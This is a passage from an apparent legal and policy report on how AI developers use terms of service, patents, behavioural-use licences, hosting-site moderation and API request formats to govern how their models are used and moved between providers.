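The terms also determine how easily a customer can fight back. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, collected the terms of 86 products between January and May 2025. They built the sample from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. At least two research assistants read each set of terms. These are some of the results:

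| Term | Products | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|
| One side may change the terms without the other's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| The user must cover certain losses of the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| A fixed amount or cap for damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Disputes must take place in a named location | 70 | 81.4% |
| The user's claims go to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| No class actions | 44 | 51.2% |

The first row matters most for safety rules. A provider that discovers a new kind of misuse can usually ban it at once, and the terms for more than half of the products require no meaningful notice of a change. American courts mostly accept clauses that let a provider change its terms, particularly when it has to give some notice, but some judges have refused to enforce agreements that one side could rewrite at will.

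The terms in the second row give providers a way to seek compensation that Henderson and Lemley do not discuss. In 64 of the 75 products that require users to cover losses, breaching the terms is enough to trigger that duty. If a victim sued the provider over a user's forbidden use, the provider could try to make the user pay. Newman and Sawicki worry instead about an ordinary user who unknowingly prompts a model to infringe a copyright and then owes the provider hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only two products promised to cover users against such claims.

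The terms in the remaining rows make a ban hard to contest. A user who thinks a provider closed an account unfairly will often have to go to arbitration, possibly in the provider's home region, and the terms may limit the claim to about $100. Some products' terms still allow small-claims court. Few people will bother, and arbitration seldom produces a public judgment that later courts can use. Newman and Sawicki argue that terms like these could slow the development of AI law. If they are right, the shortage of decided cases may last.

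The study did not count bans on harmful uses or on competition, so it does not show how common they are. It also left out the big cloud companies' AI platforms and products sold mainly under private contracts. Large customers often buy through those channels and can bargain over terms, as the Pentagon did before its litigation with Anthropic.

### Private terms or public law

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should ban harmful uses of AI directly, and that policymakers should not rely on developers' terms to prevent them. A statute is made through a public process and binds people who never agreed to a developer's terms. Companies write terms to serve their own interests, and may enforce a ban on competitors more readily than a ban on harassment. Terms can also discourage useful work. The policy for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbade users to circumvent its safety measures and made no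 exception for researchers testing them in good faith.

Henderson and Lemley's main example of misplaced trust is California's AI Transparency Act. It requires developers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a licence has much force if nobody owns the weights. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system once the licence is revoked. That duty comes from the statute, so a state could enforce it even if the contract were worthless. Lawmakers who want to use private licences could copy this provision.

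There is a reasonable case for private terms even if courts would not enforce them. Business customers may comply to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that unenforceable non-compete clauses still changed people's behaviour. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that private terms can also cover speech that the US Constitution prevents legislators from banning, including some hate speech and disinformation. A developer can also revise its terms in a day, while legislation may take years. Like lock-in, though, private terms mainly restrain legitimate customers, who want to keep their accounts and avoid trouble.

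## What AI firms' patents cover and how they are licensed

A patent can reach further than a contract or copyright because its owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention even if they have never dealt with the owner and copied nothing. This right lasts until about twenty years after filing. If SAS had held a valid patent on a method that World Programming's software used, writing its own code would not have protected World Programming. American law makes a narrow exception for firms that were already using a method commercially at least a year before the patent owner filed.

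A developer with the right patent might therefore be able to make safety checks a condition of compatibility.

### How far a patent reaches

A patent has a description, which explains the invention and is often broad, and numbered claims, which define what the owner can forbid. A product or method infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists.

*OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, quotes a claim from US 11,983,488, OpenAI's patent on text editing. The claimed method starts from an empty prompt and the user's instructions, generates text using at least one of two named randomness settings, and replaces part of the text when the user gives new instructions. It also includes further training the model on the generated text. A rival whose editor does everything except this extra training does not infringe the claim.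 IPKat calls the scope of OpenAI's granted patents "remarkably broad", which seems truer of the subjects they cover than of this claim.

A broader patent claim is harder to avoid infringing but also harder to get. *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, by the patent scholar Dennis Crouch, quotes a claim from a pending OpenAI application that covers any system that takes a text and a user's instructions and has a language model replace part of the text. Most AI writing tools do that. But a claim fails if it covers something already public (prior art), and there is a lot of prior art that a claim this broad could cover.

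American law also bars patents on abstract ideas. IP Author reproduces a US examiner's rejection of claims on AI assistants that summarise information, request permission and coordinate tasks between people. The examiner considered these to be ways of organising human activity that merely used AI as a tool. A patent claim on the general idea of an agent asking permission before it acts would probably meet the same objection. A claim on a specific technical method for doing so would have a better chance.

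A patent owner has to publish how the invention works, so a firm that wants to keep a method hidden will prefer a trade secret. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing, though in the United States an applicant can ask for a longer delay. A rival can therefore build a product without knowing that someone has already applied for a patent on part of it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

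The fullest count of OpenAI's patents comes from PatentVest, a commercial adviser. Its *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found 69 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) in OpenAI's name in July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself, none before mid-2022, and got the other 20 by buying Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company, and Rockset, a database company. Because OpenAI often files one invention in several ways, PatentVest thinks the 69 families contain only about 34 to 36 distinct inventions. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* lists 140 patents, 46 of them granted. This total is higher probably because GreyB counts individual filings.

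Anthropic owned about 17 patent families but had filed only about one itself. That patent, granted in August 2025, covers an agent that operates software through its screen interface. Anthropic acquired nearly all the others, and patent office records list IBM on the oldest one.

PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can see, such as product features, and keeps the science secret or publishes it. It found no patent on a model's architecture, on pre-training or on an alignment method. The finding on alignment methods is now out of date, because by September 2026 the listing in IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC* included a filing called "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies". OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) had introduced the method of that name, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The filing's title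 alone doesn't establish how much of the method OpenAI is trying to claim. American law gives inventors a year to file after they publish their own work, though European law generally doesn't, so publication is not always the permanent bar to patenting that PatentVest takes it to be.

Several other OpenAI filings concern the interfaces where safety rules apply. PatentVest summarized the filings mostly from their descriptions, so the claims may be narrower than its summaries. The last column is an inference from those summaries.

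| OpenAI filing | Status in July 2026 | Method | Who could probably avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 12,591,766, Responses API | Granted | The server keeps calling tools until the model signals that it has finished | A service that leaves the tool calls to the customer's software |
| US 2026/0073295, hidden reasoning | Application | The model reasons privately, and a cheaper model writes a summary for the user | A developer that shows the reasoning itself |
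| US 12,406,207, custom assistants | Granted | An evaluator model checks each user-made assistant against policy before release | A platform that uses human reviewers, or none |
| US 2024/362421, moderation | Application | A training loop repeatedly cleans the data for a harmful-content filter | A developer that trains its filter another way, or has no filter |

The Responses API patent is the one most likely to matter to a company that copies OpenAI's request format. Customers expect a compatible service to behave like the original, and a rival that reproduces that behaviour may use the patented method. Copying the field names alone does not infringe a patent on what the server does.

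### The plugins patent

US patent 11,922,144 covers the arrangement behind ChatGPT plugins, an early way for the chatbot to use outside services. According to PatentVest, a company that runs an online service posts a small file, called a manifest, at a predictable address on its website. The AI system reads the file's description of what the service can do, then calls the service for the user, so no engineer has to connect the two by hand.

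If the claims match this description, OpenAI could sue a rival whose assistant finds services in the same way. It probably couldn't stop a rival whose engineers connect each service by hand, because no manifest would be involved. Software that uses MCP connects to a server and requests a list of its tools, so it doesn't have to look for a file at a fixed address. Whether that difference is enough to avoid infringement would depend on how a court read the claims.

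*Schema-based integration of external APIs with natural language applications* (Mishchenko, Medina and colleagues, 2024), a related patent with the same title, omits the manifest from its abstract. The abstract describes a method that identifies a service from the user's request, integrates it, calls it and returns the result. Almost any assistant that adds tools on request could fit that description, but an abstract does not determine what a patent covers.

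A later related patent, US 12,547,480, adds a check that the manifest is on the publisher's own domain, so that an impostor cannot pose as a trusted service. A rival could guard against impostors in another way, such as with a directory of approved services. Each of these patents covers its method whether the user is booking a restaurant or sending stolen data to an accomplice, so OpenAI could restrict harmful uses only through licence terms.

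### The screen-operating agent

The other filing, US 2025/348183, describes an agent that works through a nearly invisible window laid over the user's other programs. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to a model, which replies with an instruction such as where to click. Before the agent acts, a safety layer reads the model's written description of the planned action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A small validator model can also check whether the click will land on the intended button. The agent then passes the click to the program underneath.

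The number identifies a published application, not a granted patent. PatentVest still listed it as an application in July 2026, so OpenAI had probably not obtained the patent by then. OpenAI cannot sue for infringement unless it obtains the patent, after which it can sometimes also claim a royalty for earlier use.

If the patent office granted a claim to the whole arrangement, OpenAI could stop a rival from combining the overlay with this kind of safety check, but not from offering an agent that works only inside a web browser, with no overlay. The rival could also make its agent safer in other ways. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes the company's own screen-operating agent, lists refusals of high-risk tasks, requests for confirmation before critical actions, and active monitoring.

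Including the safety check in a claim gives rivals a reason to leave the check out, because they could avoid infringing that way. If the claim covered only the overlay, a rival would need a licence with or without the check, and OpenAI could make the check a condition of the licence.

### The patent pledge

OpenAI has promised to limit how it uses its patents. The pledge is one sentence long and consists mostly of exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates it to 11 October 2024, though OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) now carries a later date.

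OpenAI pledges "to only use our patents defensively" but, as Crouch points out, does not define "defensively". The pledge at least allows OpenAI to countersue a company that sues it for patent infringement.

A party loses this protection if it threatens or asserts "a claim" against OpenAI or starts "a proceeding". Neither phrase mentions patents, so read literally they could cover a newspaper that sues over copyright or a company that complains to a regulator. A party also loses the protection if it helps someone else do these things, which could include paying for another firm's lawsuit.

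The last exception is for anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that ordinary competition and fair criticism could both count as harm. It adds that a rival whose model makes things up could be said to harm any customers who also use OpenAI's products. On that reading, the exception would cover most of the companies OpenAI might want to sue.

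OpenAI could also use the exception for safety, by arguing that a rival's reckless agent harms users and so falls outside the pledge. But the exception would make a poor safety rule because it gives the rival no standard to meet. It also mentions only OpenAI and its users, so a cyberattack on a hospital that has never used ChatGPT might not count.

MBHB also doubts that the pledge binds OpenAI. In its view, a statement on a website is not a contract, OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and it probably would not bind a company that bought the patents. Crouch contrasts OpenAI's pledge with IBM's irrevocable 2005 pledge not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software.

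MBHB probably goes too far in saying that the pledge would be no defence to a lawsuit. American courts can stop a patent owner from enforcing a patent against someone it has misled into relying on a promise not to enforce it. The High Court in London has also given some force to a pledge that Moderna made in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. When Moderna later sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the court, which was the first to analyse such a pledge, treated it as a real consent, but one that Moderna could withdraw. OpenAI's pledge would be harder to rely on because it has no time limit and depends on how OpenAI judges the other party's behaviour, whereas Moderna's at least referred to a public event.

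Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* notes that the pledge also leaves OpenAI free to enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. OpenAI does not seem to have tested the pledge so far by suing for patent infringement. Lumenci, a patent consultancy, reports no litigation over the company's patents.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

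Some of OpenAI's competitors have gone further and licensed patents to one another. In April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft announced the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* also lists Block and Figma as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group as board observers.

*Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) describes the terms of the commons. Each member gets a non-exclusive licence to use the others' patents in foundation models (large general-purpose models) and their supporting software, including training software. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces, user applications and versions of a model built for a particular field.

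Among the members, IBM owns about 60% of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft about 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. Anthropic therefore gets access to far more patents than it contributes, though about 41% of its small portfolio probably qualifies. Scherer says the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but ip fray uses the same figure for everything they have filed or acquired since 2019, which would include many patents outside the licence.

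SAIL's organisers want to spare members the cost of lawsuits and licensing demands. They modelled it on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to assert patents against Linux, the open-source operating system. But SAIL protects members only from one another's patent claims. When Scherer wrote, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined.

Neither account mentions a safety condition. A member that has licensed its foundation-model patents on these terms can hardly use them to make another member adopt a safeguard. It has more freedom to do so with patents on applications and user interfaces, which the terms exclude. Anthropic's patent on an agent that operates software may well be one of these. Many of the permission steps that govern what agents may do are also in applications and user interfaces.

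### Patent grants in open-source licences

Developers also give up patent rights when they release software or weights under certain open-source licences. Under the Apache License 2.0, everyone who contributes to a project grants its users a free, worldwide patent licence. It covers any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe, either alone or in combination with the project. The contributor cannot revoke this licence, but a user who files a patent suit claiming that the project infringes loses it.

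The patent grant covers the released code but not the format it uses. If OpenAI releases a program under this licence, people can use and modify it without fear of being sued over the patents it needs. A company that writes a compatible program from scratch doesn't get the same protection, even if both programs send identical messages. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so users have to argue that permission to use the software implies permission under the patents.

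These grants have no safety exception. A user who removes a safety check from an Apache-licensed agent keeps the patent licence for the original code. A developer that wants to use its patents to require safe use must therefore publish under a different licence.

### Licensing a patent on safety conditions

Patent owners in biotechnology have already attached ethical conditions to licences. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to Monsanto for agriculture. The licence barred Monsanto from using CRISPR for gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population, and for sterile seeds that farmers would have to buy every year. Monsanto accepted the limits because it wanted the technology for other crops.

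An AI developer could try something similar. OpenAI, for example, could seek a patent on the overlay alone and license it free to any company whose agents screened every action before taking it. For this to work, the patent would need to cover something rivals wanted for commercial reasons and could not easily build another way. CRISPR came close to that for gene editing, but the overlay does not, because a rival can build an agent for web browsers or connect it directly to other programs.

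Enforcement would also be difficult. Much of an AI service runs on its operator's own servers, so the patent owner would need a right to inspect them, which a company that had never taken a licence would not have granted. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, American courts have not automatically ordered infringers to stop. If a court awarded only money, the rival could pay and carry on without the check. An American patent also has little force against someone who runs an open-weight agent entirely abroad.

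Patent owners would have even less control over final use. Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, once a patent owner or an authorised licensee sells a product, the owner can't use the patent to restrict what the buyer does with it. OpenAI might require a licensee to ship its agent software with a safety check, but if the licensee sold copies outright, OpenAI would probably need a contract to stop buyers from turning the check off.

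A group like SAIL could offer a larger incentive by making a safety check a condition of membership, since a company that dropped the check would lose access to every member's patents. That might influence a firm worried about IBM's portfolio. But SAIL is trying to recruit more companies by charging a low fee and imposing few obligations, and each new condition would give the large developers that have stayed out another reason not to join.

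## How widely restrictive model licences are used and obeyed

Safety conditions in AI patent licences are still mostly hypothetical, but many developers already put such conditions in the licences for downloadable models. Researchers have counted how many models carry these behavioural-use licences and how often the terms stay attached when someone reuses a model, but these counts don't measure how much harm the licences prevent.

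### What the licences require

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues set out the proposal in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), which first circulated in 2020. They argued that companies follow ethical guidelines only voluntarily and that legislation is slow, whereas a developer can attach a licence to a model immediately.

Some of their sample clauses come from published ethical principles. These clauses include bans on spreading propaganda, on letting people mistake an AI for a human, and on imitating someone's voice or appearance to damage their reputation. Other clauses follow from a model's known weaknesses. For example, the developer of a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States could forbid users to forecast weather elsewhere with it.

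The paper's sample licence imposes two main duties. Anyone who distributes any part of the model must include a complete copy of the licence. Each recipient also agrees that neither they nor "any third party subject to Your control" will use the model, or anything derived from it, for a forbidden purpose. If a recipient breaks this promise, the licensor may end the licence and demand that they return or destroy every copy.

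Only the owner of the intellectual property, or someone the owner appoints, can enforce the licence. The owner can sue for breach of contract or for infringement, though an infringement claim is doubtful if nobody holds copyright in the weights. If a user clones someone's voice in breach of the licence, the victim would have to rely on other law. Contractor and colleagues concede that an independent developer may be unable to afford a case against a large corporation, and suggest public lists of violations and free legal help. They also expect many companies to comply without a lawsuit, because their lawyers check licences before staff deploy new software.

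### One model and three later parties

Suppose a laboratory releases a speech model under the sample licence, including the ban on damaging imitations. A hobbyist modifies the model to handle regional accents and uploads the new version. A start-up merges that version with another model by combining their weights. A hosting company serves the merged model through an API, and one of its customers uses it to fake a politician's confession.

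| Step | Duty under the sample licence | How the restriction can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist modifies the model | Include the whole licence with the upload | The hobbyist uploads only the weights, or labels them "Apache 2.0" |
| The start-up merges it | Include the licence with the merged model | The start-up trusts the hobbyist's label, or uses only the other model's licence |
| The hosting company serves it | Avoid forbidden uses, and keep third parties under its control from them | Customers receive answers but no copy of the model, and may not count as under the company's control |

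If the hobbyist leaves out the licence, the two companies may never learn of the ban, and the laboratory would struggle to show that either had agreed to it. The hobbyist has broken the licence but may not be worth suing.

The restriction can fail at the last step even if everyone upstream complies. Some newer licences are written to close this gap. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), an interpretability paper that sets out the licences of the models it uses, notes that Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 apply to anyone who redistributes or provides a model derived from it. The hosting company could also copy the ban into its own terms and close the customer's account. The company would then be enforcing the ban through its control of its own service, and the laboratory would have no part in it.

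### The early growth of restrictive licences

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) studied the first wave of these licences in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*. They interviewed four researchers who had released well-known AI projects under such licences, compared 77 clauses from seven licences, and counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

In January 2024, 174,163 project pages on Hugging Face listed a licence. Of these, 41,700 (24.0%) used a Responsible AI License (RAIL), the most common family of behavioural-use licences, up from 209 in September 2022. The often-repeated estimate of about 40,000 by the end of 2023 comes from these counts.

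Much of the growth came from a few popular releases, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the many models that people derived from them, so the total doesn't mean that 40,000 developers each decided to restrict their work. RAIL licences ranked second by number of projects but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

McDuff and colleagues sorted the 77 clauses into 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medical or military uses. One interviewee thought people would struggle to tell "license A and B" apart, and another said their team lacked the expertise to write a licence. A developer who combines several models will probably have to obey the strictest terms of each. Several sets of terms can also apply when a company hosts someone else's model. For one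 such model, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms and model licence, along with Apache 2.0 and Google's Gemma terms and prohibited-use policy.

For these reasons McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses, but not a single licence for everyone. A roboticist they interviewed needed a ban on destroying property, which other licences lacked. They propose a licence generator like the one Creative Commons offers, with a fixed core of restrictions and a menu of extra ones. In the example above, standard clauses would help the start-up understand what it had agreed to, provided the hobbyist had passed the licence on.

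### Later counts

Three later studies found smaller shares. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected licence labels from Hugging Face in April 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weighted popular models by number of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

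| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 licensed projects, January 2024 | 24.0% (RAIL only) |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 605,367 labelled models, April 2025 | 19.0% (all AI-specific licences) |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of popular models, January to August 2025 | 9.7% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 21.2% |

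Each study in the table counted something different, so the table doesn't show a trend. In the series from Longpre and colleagues, which is better for that purpose, licences with a use policy fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 61.4% of models had permissive licences, which let people use a model for any purpose if they keep the required notices.

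### The licences of the leading families

The main open-weight families differ, and some have changed their terms from one release to the next.

| Family | Licence | Does it ban harmful uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3.1: Meta's own community licence | Yes |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2: Google's own terms; Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 | Gemma 2 yes, Gemma 4 no |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0; Qwen2.5-3B: a non-commercial research licence | Only in a separate usage policy |
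| DeepSeek | First V3 release: DeepSeek's own licence; R1: MIT | V3 yes, R1 no |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K2: a modified MIT licence | No, but very large commercial users must display the model's name |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B v0.3: Apache 2.0 | No |

Overall, licence terms are becoming more permissive, and Google made the clearest change. The older *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporated a policy on prohibited uses. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma release to use that licence. Google told developers in *Gemma 4* (2026) that they could now build without needing to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

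Google dropped its use restrictions for people who downloaded Gemma's weights, whom it couldn't monitor, but kept them for people who used the model on Google's servers, where it could refuse requests. When Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum what the terms permitted (*GEMMA API. Important question*), the reply was that Google's prohibited-use policy still covered anyone who used Gemma through its API.

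Competition probably explains part of the shift. A company that can get a similar model under Apache 2.0 has little reason to have its lawyers study a list of forbidden uses. Contractor and colleagues rely on legal review to make companies comply, but it can also deter companies from using a restricted model. Contractor and colleagues cite research which found that permissive licences attracted more contributors to open-source software projects, sometimes at the expense of competing projects with stricter terms.

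Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen but released most of the models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's model pages and licences don't mention the policy. They also argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad for a separate policy to take back.

Longpre and colleagues found that models that users must accept terms to download, such as Llama, have gained a larger share of downloads since 2022, though that share was still under 4% in 2025.

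### Whether the terms survive reuse

When developers adapt one model into another, they usually keep the licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a model and a version that someone had trained further, and found that the label changed in 14.98% of them. Many of the parent models already had permissive licences, so restrictive licences could be kept less often than this figure suggests. The changes tended to be from Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences to Apache and MIT. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear enforcement.

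Applications rarely keep the restrictive licence terms of the models they use. For their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 136,375 projects that ran models from Hugging Face. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the application carried a licence of the same kind only 0.4% of the time. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 4.2% in a later sample of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. They give the example of StarCoder, a code-writing model with a behavioural-use licence. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not use a licence in the same category.

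These figures probably overstate how many programmers broke the terms. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by looking for code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face. A programmer can put an MIT licence on that code without claiming to relicense the model, and whoever runs the code gets the weights from a page that shows the original terms. The researchers acknowledge that they tracked licence labels and not the full legal text.

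The estimated rate of violations also depends heavily on the rules a researcher applies. In the 2025 audit, 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications broke the model's licence under Jewitt and colleagues' own rules. Under the European Commission's licence-comparison rules, the rate was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own figure because the Commission's rules were not designed for AI licences. But their rules treat an application as non-compliant if it doesn't include the model's terms, and it is unclear whether an application has to include those terms when it doesn't include the model itself.

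Programmers also neglect undemanding terms. Permissive licences require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it checked lacked the full licence text. Only 5.75% of the applications that used models with complete notices kept those notices. Carelessness may therefore explain the missing safety terms better than objections to them.

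### Hosting sites as enforcers

A developer rarely knows who has its weights, but a hosting site can see what people upload and can take it down. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) shows how this makes Hugging Face an enforcer of other people's licences. Its content policy lets it restrict anything that violates an "applicable License", and it has no fixed list of applicable licences.

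In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users generate songs in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The model was built with voice-conversion software whose licence banned religious and political activities, and Hugging Face's staff cited that ban. The site at first redacted part of the takedown request. After press coverage it said the request came from the rights holder, but Gorwa and Veale still consider it unclear whether there was official pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently left many of the projects available in Europe.

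In this case a restriction carried over from one project to the next, and a host enforced it without going to court. But the restriction did little for safety. Many countries would protect the songs as political satire. A host that enforces every licence will also enforce badly written ones, and here Hugging Face's staff had to decide for themselves what counted as political.

Hosts can also strengthen a licence before anyone breaks it. Hugging Face lets any developer require users to click to accept the terms and share their contact details before they can access a model, which gives the developer a record of who agreed.

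A host doesn't always need a licence to act against a model. In 2022, before it had a detailed content policy, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. It could do this because it ran the site. A licence mainly gives a host a reason to act and gives the original developer grounds to ask the host to do so.

### The defence of licences as norms

Chae and colleagues accept that developers will seldom detect violations or win in court, but they think use policies are still worth having because they set out what members of a community expect of one another. Hosts can build on these policies by asking users to acknowledge the risks before downloading, letting people report misuse, giving well-documented models more visibility, and removing models that repeatedly cause trouble. Chae and colleagues also propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 with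 the use policy attached, so that the licence and the policy no longer conflict.

Like other private terms, use policies mainly restrain legitimate users, including people who would otherwise misuse a model without realising it. Even if restrictive licences were widely adopted and their text was reliably preserved, that would not show that they prevent harm. A fraudster can keep the full text and ignore it, and an application that has lost the text may be harmless.

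Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates over time across models with stronger and weaker policies, and running experiments on how developers respond to those policies. They expect cause and effect to be hard to separate. A fair comparison would also have to account for each model's capability, because people who intend harm will presumably choose the most capable model they can run, whatever its licence.

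## Request formats: what customers can move between model providers

Copyright probably won't stop a rival from building a service that accepts another developer's request format. OpenAI's Chat Completions format became a de facto standard because many companies built services that accept it.

### How Chat Completions spread

OpenAI's first API took text and continued it. According to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025), OpenAI built that API's successor, Chat Completions, "famously in a single weekend". A Chat Completions request contains a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "system" for the application's instructions, "user" for the person's questions and "assistant" for the model's earlier answers. The customer's software keeps the conversation and sends all of it with every request, so the customer always has a copy to send to another provider.

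Competitors soon accepted the same request format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, programmers who use OpenAI's software library can try Claude by changing the web address, the API key and the model name. Google's Gemini accepts the format too. In January 2026, Willison wrote in *Open Responses* that "so many other products" had cloned Chat Completions that it would have been the natural basis for a common standard.

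OpenAI no longer fully controls how people extend the Chat Completions format. It released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning users can read, but the format had no official field for reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies hosting the model to follow a convention from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models.

### Why OpenAI introduced the Responses API

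OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so customers using Chat Completions can't send it back with the next request, and the model has to start its reasoning again. The Responses API, which OpenAI launched in 2025, solves this by keeping the reasoning on OpenAI's servers. The customer sends the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI retrieves the rest. OpenAI can also run tools such as web search on its own servers within a single request.

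Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better through the Responses API on TAUBench, a test of customer-service agents. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Both results come from OpenAI.

Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that storing conversations on the server has no inherent advantage. If OpenAI handed over the reasoning, customers could send it back themselves, as they do with everything else. Coffey and Mital partly confirm this, since they say the design was meant partly to protect hidden reasoning. But hosted tools are a separate benefit, and customers don't have to let OpenAI store their conversations. They can turn storage off, receive the reasoning in an encrypted form that only OpenAI can read, and send it back with the next request.

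OpenAI still supports Chat Completions but recommends Responses for all new projects, and its hosted tools don't work natively with the older format. Rivals that copied Chat Completions therefore support a widely used format that is no longer OpenAI's main one.

### What Open Responses opened

In January 2026 OpenAI and several partners published Open Responses, a specification based on the Responses API that any company may implement. Hugging Face's *Open Responses* (2026) says that OpenAI initiated the specification and that much of the industry still used Chat Completions. The backers now listed are OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Red Hat, Vercel, Hugging Face, OpenRouter and four projects for running open models: LM Studio, Ollama, vLLM and Llama Stack. Anthropic and Google are not on the list.

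Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026) says that the project belongs to a Linux Foundation company and that a committee of the project's maintainers, each with one vote, decides technical questions. OpenAI therefore can't change the shared specification alone, though it can still change its own API. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* notes that OpenAI would gain if competitors had to adapt to its approach. It isn't clear that this has happened. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* reports a developer's prediction that makers of open models will support both Open Responses and Anthropic's format, which Ollama had just adopted.

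OpenAI's Responses API patent covers a method much like the one in the specification, and opening the format did not necessarily give others the right to use that method. The charter puts code under Apache 2.0 but documentation under a Creative Commons licence that expressly excludes patent rights. A company that writes its own server from the documentation alone may have only OpenAI's patent pledge to rely on.

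Open Responses' *Specification* divides a conversation into "items", such as a message, a tool call or a piece of reasoning. A reasoning item has three fields:

- **Content** holds the raw reasoning.
- **Encrypted content** holds a protected version that the customer can store and return but not read.
- **Summary** holds a short account that is safe to show users.

All three are optional, and a provider can fill in any of them according to its safety policies and business needs. Two services can therefore both comply even if one shows everything the model wrote and the other shows nothing.

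Providers may also add their own item types if they put their name in front, as in "openai:web_search_call". Another provider may not be able to handle such an item, or any conversation record that contains one. Databricks, which hosts models from many developers, directs customers who want OpenAI's models to OpenAI's own version of the format because the open one supports fewer features (*Query a model with the Open Responses API*).

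The specification includes one control that matters for safety. A customer can list the tools a model may use for a particular request, and the server must block calls to any others. But the customer writes the list, so the rule doesn't limit the customer.

### Moving a claims tool from OpenAI to Anthropic

Suppose the software firm that makes the insurer's claims tool wants to switch it from an OpenAI model to Claude. The tool lets the model call one function, which takes a claim number and returns the file. An employee is halfway through a flooded-kitchen claim. The model has fetched the file, reasoned privately about the policy's exclusions and asked when the leak began.

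If the tool uses Chat Completions, the firm makes the three changes Anthropic describes. It can then move the messages and the function's name, description and parameters. A request with an attached policy document returns an error, because Anthropic's compatibility layer doesn't accept files. The firm may also have to rewrite prompts it tuned to OpenAI's model.

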